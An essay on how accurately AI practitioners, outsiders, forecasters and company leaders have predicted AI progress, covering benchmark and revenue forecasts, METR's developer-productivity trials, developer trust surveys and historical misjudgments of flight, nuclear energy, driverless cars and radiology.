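| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | Cybench (hacking competitions) at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | Year AI solves an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 | 2026 |
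| LEAP experts | November to December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | 33% within weeks |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Longest time horizon in 2026, at 80% success | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

The AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. The respondents' overall record is good evidence that people can work in AI and still forecast its progress well. But most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, so they probably followed the field more closely than the average engineer. No group of outsiders answered the same questions.

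Their largest mistake on a benchmark looks a little like the one Yudkowsky described. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents had written and noticed that some people who guessed too low on Cybench had cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the trend. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. Respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk to "high", but OpenAI did so. They had not expected models to help people without expert training much.

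LEAP's experts made much less accurate forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast.

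One reader objected that the benchmark's current set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that those four had not solved, so luck might explain part of the jump. A model that solves 14 percent of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, and a lucky top score is more likely than that because the benchmark reports the best of many models. But Todd gives a best score of 53 percent for the end of 2025, which is hard to explain by luck.

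Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. When Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, he forecast a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected, and 97 percent in 2030. AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had been right about the 2025 score eight months before Todd made his forecast, so the information needed to do better was available.

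The best model's time horizon passed the public's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed, and came within 25 minutes of the other two groups' forecasts. Todd had forecast six hours and in October thought that forecast was on track.

Superforecasters gave the highest median of the three groups on that question, after giving the lowest probabilities in the XPT. A group that has forecast AI poorly can evidently learn from its mistakes, as Steinhardt did.

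### The surprise in mathematics

AI researchers were most wrong about mathematics. According to Todd, the median respondent to ESPAI's December 2024 round expected AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Respondents the year before had said 27 years, or about 2050, so the expected date moved about four years later despite another year of progress.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). Researchers had expected this to take about 30 years, but it took 21 months. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

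Other groups did little better. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that they gave 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more, so some were much closer than the median. Todd had given 7 percent by the end of 2027.

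The ESPAI researchers, who are practitioners, underestimated AI by decades, but there is no sign that outsiders would have done better. The error may also have had little to do with everyday failures. Todd says he had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. It was reasonable to think AI might lack the second ability, and someone who had never corrected a chatbot's mistakes could just as easily have thought so.

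The few people whose forecasts came close had expected rapid progress. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would appear within a year, a prediction Marcus called "pure fantasy". Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which missed by only about eight months.

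The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, based on 17 forecasters, but some questions produce different answers. This one requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open long after AI has found a proof.

Mathematics is also an extreme case. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviews her own predictions midway through the year. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, where several systems had just achieved perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but roughly where she had expected in logistics and video.

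### Company leaders and AI 2027

Leaders of AI companies have often predicted faster progress than occurred. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. The blogger jessicata marked this as false in *2025 in AI predictions*, although readers disagreed about whether he had meant lines of code or useful work. AI has since come to write most of the code at the leading companies. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and jessicata judged this mostly false.

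Some failed predictions came nearly true a year later. One person forecast a score of 75 percent by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The best score by then was about 37 percent, but in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools.

Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata checked had overestimated AI. She notes a selection effect, since people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one success among five settled predictions, but it deliberately collects the "loudest" ones. Such lists are good evidence that famous predictions often fail, but poor evidence of what the average AI engineer expects.

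Todd compared the groups over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were nearly the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. His comparison is informal because the leaders weren't answering a fixed list of questions, so he had to choose which of their public remarks to count.

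The leaders' record is consistent with the practitioner claim, given their early access to new models, their need to raise money and their limited contact with everyday failures. A fairer test would also score the engineers' forecasts, but few exist.

Schrittwieser, the Anthropic researcher who compared talk of an AI bubble to the early days of COVID-19, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The best model METR had measured by May 2026 had a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. GPT-5's horizon had been about 5.3 times as long at a 50 percent success rate as at 80 percent. If that ratio still held, the new model's 50 percent horizon was about 16 hours. His forecast was therefore probably right at a 50 percent success rate and wrong at 80 percent.

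The most detailed forecast of fast progress is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. They later raised the figure to 75 percent, and in August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent.

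The individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted. Its annualized revenue, about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters' model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published graph showed, because the graph contained an error.

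Progress slower than the scenario doesn't necessarily mean that its creators were too optimistic overall, because they described the course of events they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. In November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, which they called very unexpected. Their calculation relies on METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Even people who forecast unusually fast progress can apparently underestimate it on some measures while overestimating it on others.

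### Revenue, jobs and paid work

The AI Digest respondents predicted benchmark scores well but greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One participant reported in Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

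Part of the error concerned the level, and part the trend. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on old data. Epoch AI thinks the true figure was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Respondents then expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from their starting point, while it really grew 4.75-fold from the true one, a difference of another 1.4 times. Multiplying the two gives

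1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9,

which is the whole gap between $16 billion and $30.4 billion. A more recent starting figure would have removed about half of the error without anyone changing their view of how fast AI was advancing.

AI companies' revenue has repeatedly exceeded forecasts. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 forecast that the largest company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high. Use of AI at work also grew faster than most of the panel expected. At the end of 2025, AI was helping with 5.7 percent of work tasks, compared with a typical forecast of 4 percent.

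Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth, but they overestimated its effect on public opinion. The AI Digest respondents thought that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6 percent did. So people who underestimate what AI can do won't necessarily underestimate all its effects on society, and unemployment is a poor way to score forecasts of AI's abilities.

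*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark that is closer to ordinary work than most. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and the next-best models listed scored about 21 percent.

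The index measures capability, not adoption. None of the contests above included a forecast for it, so it can't show which group was right. But it is evidence against the idea that AI has improved quickly only on neat problems with known answers. In 13 months, the odds that the best agent would do acceptable work on a project rose about 27-fold. Its work was still unacceptable on almost six in ten projects, down from more than 97 in 100.

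## How well developers judge the AI tools they use

Forecasts of AI progress start from a judgment of what AI can do now. Software developers can get this wrong, even though many use AI for hours a day and see its mistakes. In a 2025 experiment, experienced developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Surveys show that many developers distrust AI's output, but that doesn't mean they underestimate how useful it is. Some people seem to underrate AI because they judge it by an old or basic version, which is a different problem from working too closely with it.

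### METR's trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

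Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, spending about two hours on each. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes other developers requested.

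The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

In the raw data, developers took 34 percent more time with AI. But the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and after adjusting for this the researchers estimated 19 percent. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

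| | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

With only 16 developers, the measurement of the slowdown was imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent more time. Even if the true slowdown was only 2 percent, the developers' final estimate was wrong by 22 percentage points.

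The developers knew their work well enough that their time predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. But they misjudged AI's contribution, even though they often saw it fail. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. After this experience, their estimate of the time AI saved them fell only from 24 percent to 20, which closed 4 of the 43 points between their forecast and the result.

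One likely reason is that developers can see a bad suggestion more easily than they can notice lost time. METR's developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never found out how long it would have taken the other way. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, participants saw the algorithm's errors directly. Some of METR's developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

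### Who overrated the tools most

The developers' estimates were much too high. They should have been too low if seeing failures every day made people underrate current AI, so the trial counts against the simplest form of the practitioner claim. It fits the outsider claim better, because the economists, who didn't do this work, overrated the tools more than the developers did.

But the machine learning experts worked at leading AI companies and universities, and their average forecast was within a percentage point of the economists'. Knowing how AI systems are built apparently didn't help them, though the developers may have benefited a little from knowing the projects. The experts had received a detailed description of the study and stood to earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. Their optimism had some basis in research, since Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments that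 found speedups of 21 and 56 percent on artificial programming tasks.

The trial can't show whether seeing failures made the developers less optimistic than the experts, because knowing their own projects could also have done so. It also doesn't show that they overrated what AI could do. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation or important tests. A developer could correctly see that the AI had solved the main problem, then spend more time than expected on the rest.

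Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect on speed.

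METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join an experiment that would make them do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

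Holding back tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose the new developers withheld a quarter of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time these took. If all tasks take equally long by hand, the true saving would be

0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 50% = 15.5%,

about four times the measured one. METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. The tools were also changing quickly. *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026), a blog post, notes that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the hype about coding agents "exaggerated" in October 2025 but had changed his mind by late January.

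Some developers reported very large speedups, but the first trial showed how unreliable such reports can be. Some Anthropic staff told Sacher and colleagues that AI had cut the time for some tasks to a quarter or less, and these reports may be unreliable too. Nobody has established whether developers still overrate their tools.

In early 2025, the returning developers wrongly believed that AI was saving them 20 percent of their time. If METR's later figure for them is roughly right, the tools were saving them about 18 percent within about a year. When tools improve this fast, an overestimate may become accurate within months. The 19 percent slowdown describes models from early 2025, so anyone who still cites it as a fact about AI coding tools is making the mistake that Bowman found among language researchers.

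### Rising use and falling trust

The largest surveys of developers come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

| Year | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 70% or more | | |
| 2024 | 62% | 70% or more | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | 83% | 62% | new question | new question |

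The figures for use up to 2025 come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and those for trust and distrust come from The Decoder and Tech Brew (2025). The 2026 figure for use comes from Antipov's *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся* (2026), a Russian news report. As Our World in Data points out, the respondents are not a random sample of developers, and in 2026 Stack Overflow reworded its question about use.

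Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* included a new question about trust, with more precise answers to choose from. Of the respondents, 48 percent trust AI's output when they can easily verify it, 6.6 percent trust it for many tasks, including important decisions, and 12 percent don't trust it for most work. These results aren't comparable with those from 2025, because a developer who trusts only what she can check might well have said then that she distrusted AI. Stack Overflow still compares them, adding up every answer that expresses some trust and calling the total of 87 percent a huge increase on 2025.

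Developers can sensibly use a tool they don't trust. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, asking the AI and checking its answer takes c minutes, and the answer is usable with probability p. If it isn't usable, the developer does the task by hand. The average time with AI is then

c + (1 − p) × T,

so AI saves time whenever c is less than p × T. If a task takes an hour by hand and checking takes ten minutes, AI is worth trying even if it succeeds only one time in five. If checking takes half an hour, AI has to succeed more than half the time.

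This may help explain why METR's developers lost time on projects with strict quality standards. They slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. Familiarity makes an answer quicker to check but also makes the task quicker to do by hand. Yet in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the most common use of AI in development was writing code in familiar areas, at 67 percent. Only 20 percent used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where mistakes can do more damage.

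Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers, and its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* also describes checking code as the new bottleneck. Sonar sells software for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Average trust can also fall without anyone losing trust. Suppose 62 of 100 developers use AI in 2024, and 43 percent of those users, about 27 people, trust it. In 2025, 17 more developers start using AI, and none of them trusts it. If the earlier users keep their opinions, trust among users falls to 27 in 79, or 34 percent, which is almost the whole drop Stack Overflow found. In reality some newcomers surely did trust AI, but reluctant late adopters could explain part of the fall.

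Rapid progress may keep trust low. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing shape, weight and edge, so the cook has to keep relearning it. Developers may also use tools they distrust because they expect a lot from them. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says developers experiment with AI because its promise is high, though their confidence in its reliability hasn't kept pace.

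### Whether heavier users trust AI less

In the 2026 survey, 71 percent of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62 percent of all respondents. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38 percent of daily users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47 percent of weekly users. These figures give no support to the idea that contact with failures lowers people's opinion of AI, since the heaviest users might then be expected to think worst of it. They also don't show that use improves opinions, because people who like AI are likely to use it more.

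Professional experience may matter more than hours spent with AI. The same survey found that experienced developers still turn to technical documentation first, while those in early or mid-career may start with AI. Experienced developers may be better at spotting AI's mistakes, or they may find what they need faster in the documentation.

Use of AI agents also varies by job. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use at work rose from 14 percent in 2025 to 37 percent in April 2026. Half of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40 percent of developers and 28 percent of academic researchers. Executives can also press their staff to use AI, which increases use but not trust.

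None of these surveys compares trust with how accurate the tools are. In a smaller survey by the team behind Solidity, a programming language for blockchain software, 88 percent of respondents used AI at least monthly and 45 percent distrusted its output. Those who distrusted it could be right about how often AI makes mistakes and still overestimate how much time it saves them. METR's developers rejected most of the AI's suggestions and still overestimated the time it saved.

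People also avoid AI for reasons other than thinking it works badly. Antipov reports that almost 59 percent of respondents to the 2026 survey gave a reason for deliberately avoiding it. The most common, at 17 percent, was fear of losing their skills or training their own replacement. Respondents who fear being replaced presumably expect AI to improve.

### Judging AI by an old or basic version

METR's developers mostly used the best models of early 2025, but many people form their opinions from weaker ones. In March 2026, *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* addressed readers who doubted that AI could do research because their own ChatGPT couldn't tell whether 9.9 or 9.11 was larger. It explained that free chatbots were a fairly large step below the $200-a-month versions, and that most of the recent AI-assisted research in mathematics had used the expensive ones.

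Others try a language model once, get nothing useful and assume that it can't help them, according to a speaker in an interview published by Oxford University Press. They have seen very few failures, but they never try a later model to see whether it would succeed.

Many people who know chatbots have little experience with coding agents, which can run programs and correct their own errors. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists from February and March 2026. More than 80 percent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents.

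These figures show that many people could be judging AI from an outdated or limited version, but they don't show how many people actually are. An easy test would be to randomly give some people a free chatbot and others the newest agent for a month, then ask both groups what the best AI can do. If the first group gave lower estimates, the remedy would be more contact with AI, whereas the practitioner claim suggests less.

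### Mathematicians

Mathematicians are also using AI more, though many dislike it. The share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, though some of the rise may reflect greater openness. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers between September 17 and October 8. Of these, 55 percent disliked using AI for research and 31 percent liked it, according to *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026).

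AI's failures seem to explain less of their dislike than of developers' distrust. About 70 percent said that over the previous few months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and many feared that AI would solve their problems before they could. One used AI to work on several projects at once but expected that within a year or so it would be better than they were even at planning the research. Another disliked having to check AI-written proofs for professors because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker".

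A few respondents did dismiss AI because of its failures. One had asked it to prove a minor result, received a faulty proof and called the trial "a complete and utter waste of time and money". Another found AI "deeply incompetent at original research" and suspected that mathematicians who praised it were giving it credit for their own ideas. That may have been true of the model this respondent used, but it was wrong about the best systems, since OpenAI had announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem nine days before the survey opened.

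The survey doesn't show how common such views were. Brandenberger and colleagues described it as an informal temperature check and published a random half of the written answers. They never asked how capable people thought AI was, and one respondent complained about this. Cost may have kept some people from the best models, since 62 percent of those who said how they paid for a subscription used their own money. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17 percent of respondents paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. It is unknown whether these people thought more highly of AI than those with cheaper versions.

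## Past cases of experts misjudging a technology's timing

Most forecasts of AI progress are too recent to check over more than a few years, but older technologies have longer track records. Some of the people who developed aeroplanes and nuclear energy are famous for underestimating progress, while some who built early AI programs and driverless cars are famous for overestimating it. The evidence is often less clear than these stories suggest, and only a few of the mistakes clearly came from working closely with failures.

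### Wilbur Wright in 1901

In August 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright went home to Ohio from North Carolina, where their new glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur then predicted that human flight was far off. Three versions of his prediction survive, all from later years. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's own account, in which he predicted that people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered him saying that it would not happen within a thousand years. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces a November 1908 speech in Paris, in which Wilbur said he had told Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years".

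Wilbur Wright recalled his 1901 prediction in two ways: that people would not fly for 50 years, and that they would not fly within the brothers' lifetime. The two versions nearly agree, since he was 34 in 1901 and would have been 84 after 50 years. Yudkowsky uses the 50-year version. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane on December 17, 1903, about 28 months after the prediction.

Wilbur Wright's pessimism about flight is one of the best historical examples for the claim that working closely with failures makes practitioners underestimate progress, because he explained how he reached his view. He wrote that he and his brother considered their experiments a failure when they looked at the time and money they had spent, the progress they had made and how far they still had to go. Yet they had just broken the distance record for gliding, and Octave Chanute, an older glider builder who watched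 the flights, assured them that nobody had ever done better.

The same failure led them to the solution. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

L = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the wing's area, V the speed of the air, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* describes how the brothers built a wind tunnel that autumn to find the error. They had suspected the published tables for C, but these turned out to be largely correct. The mistake was in k, which engineers had taken to be 0.005 for almost 150 years. The true value is about 0.0033, so this one number had inflated the calculated lift by half. The curvature and proportions of the wings also mattered. By mid-December 1901 the brothers had the data they needed for a much better glider.

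People further from the work were even more pessimistic. After Samuel Langley's flying machine crashed, a New York Times editorial on October 9, 1903, suggested that a working one might take one million to ten million years, but the Wrights flew 69 days later.

### Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1942

In a speech on September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to The Times, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes. Enrico Fermi's team produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction just over nine years later, on December 2, 1942.

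But Rutherford was talking about splitting atoms with a beam of protons, which used far more energy than it released. Backreaction considers his remark perfectly reasonable in that context. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* adds that he limited it to the means and knowledge of the time. Two days after the speech, Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), a 56-word report in a New Zealand newspaper, left out that qualification and said experiments had proved the hopes of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine. The newspaper treated the failure of one method as a general limit, as did the language researchers Bowman criticised.

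Rutherford may not have meant the remark as a forecast. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the possibility because he feared a new weapon.

That same month Leo Szilard, a physicist in London, thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, as If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts. He then looked for an element that could sustain one. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he gave up after experiments with indium, and on December 21, 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn had split uranium, and on January 26 he sent a telegram cancelling the withdrawal. His failures were evidence about the elements he had tried, but the element that worked was uranium. Although Szilard is usually remembered for foreseeing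 the chain reaction, he is a better example than Rutherford or Fermi of a practitioner whom failure made too pessimistic.

Around the end of January 1939, Szilard asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that a uranium chain reaction might lead to bombs. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" When they went to ask what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons and that these could sustain a chain reaction. By "remote" he meant 10 percent. Szilard and Walter Zinn observed the neutrons on March 3, and Fermi's experiment soon detected them too. The chain reaction followed within four years of the conversation.

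Events that a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance should happen about one time in ten, so one such result is weak evidence of bias. Fermi also hadn't watched attempts fail, since he was only beginning to look for the neutrons. He had already raised the possibility of a chain reaction at a meeting in Washington. Szilard thought he and Fermi disagreed about what it meant to be conservative, with Fermi wanting to play the possibility down and Szilard wanting to assume the worst and take precautions.

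### Simon, Minsky and their critic

Early AI researchers made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. Herbert Simon helped write the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, about 30 years later than they predicted. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Brad Darrach's 1970 article in Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky disputed the quotation.

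Simon and Minsky worked with computers that could do very little and must have seen programs fail constantly, but they still expected too much. Their programs had solved problems that seemed to require intelligence, and they assumed similar methods would solve the rest.

In a talk about AI forecasts, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, contrasted the optimism of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, with the pessimism of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued nine years later that AI had nearly reached its limits. Dreyfus understood the weaknesses of 1960s programs better than many of their creators did, but he was badly wrong about what would follow. In this case the practitioners overestimated progress and the outsider underestimated it, the reverse of both claims.

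### Driverless cars

The people building driverless cars in the 2010s also watched their systems fail, often from the driver's seat. Several of them, and the executives who employed them, still predicted that the technology would be ready sooner than it was.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
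| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, 2015: his team aims to spare his 11-year-old son a driving test in four and a half years | In late 2019 Waymo was just starting driverless rides for selected users near Phoenix |
| Ford, 2016: a car without a steering wheel, in large numbers, for ride services in 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

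These forecasts don't all predict the same thing. Brin was about three years late if a few suburbs count, but much later if he meant most places where people drive. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But that month California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

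Records of failures could themselves encourage optimism. California made companies report how often a human had to take over from a test car. Google's cars averaged about 1,250 miles between such interventions in 2015 and 5,100 in 2016, a fourfold improvement. Three more years at that rate would have given

5,100 × 4³ ≈ 326,000 miles.

Waymo's reported figure for 2019 was about 13,000. These numbers are a rough guide to the cars' ability, because companies had some freedom in what they counted and test routes changed. Even so, an engineer who followed the advice to look at the trend instead of current failures could have gone badly wrong by relying on a single good year.

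### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought AI would obviously outperform radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

On some narrow tasks he was about right. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney and colleagues (2020) reported that Google's system read mammograms more accurately than each of the six radiologists it was compared with. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) found that screening with AI support detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual system of two radiologists. It also required 44 percent fewer readings, though radiologists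 still took part.

Radiology employment rose instead. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025, reported that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay had risen by 48 percent since 2015. AI software was already available, as US regulators had cleared more than 700 models for radiology. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016 and used more than 250 AI models.

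Part of the explanation is that reading images is only part of the job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which it took up 36 percent of radiologists' time. Suppose AI had taken over all of it and left everything else unchanged. Each patient would then need 64 percent as much of a radiologist's time, so the number of jobs would stay the same if demand for scans grew by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56.

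Cheaper and faster scans can increase demand. Many models also handle only one disease or one type of image, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for the result.

Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to read most scans together, which would make radiologists much more efficient.

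In 2016 Hinton knew as well as anyone how quickly neural networks were learning to recognise images, but he had little reason to know what radiologists do besides reading scans. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who ran a medical AI centre at Stanford University, knew both the technology and the work, and he predicted that radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't. Forecasting how AI will affect a job requires both kinds of knowledge, and an expert may have only one of them.

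### Why striking mistakes prove little

Wilbur Wright told an audience in Paris about his prediction while accepting a gold medal for flying. If he had given up in 1901, nobody would have asked about it, and it would have seemed sensible for at least a while longer.

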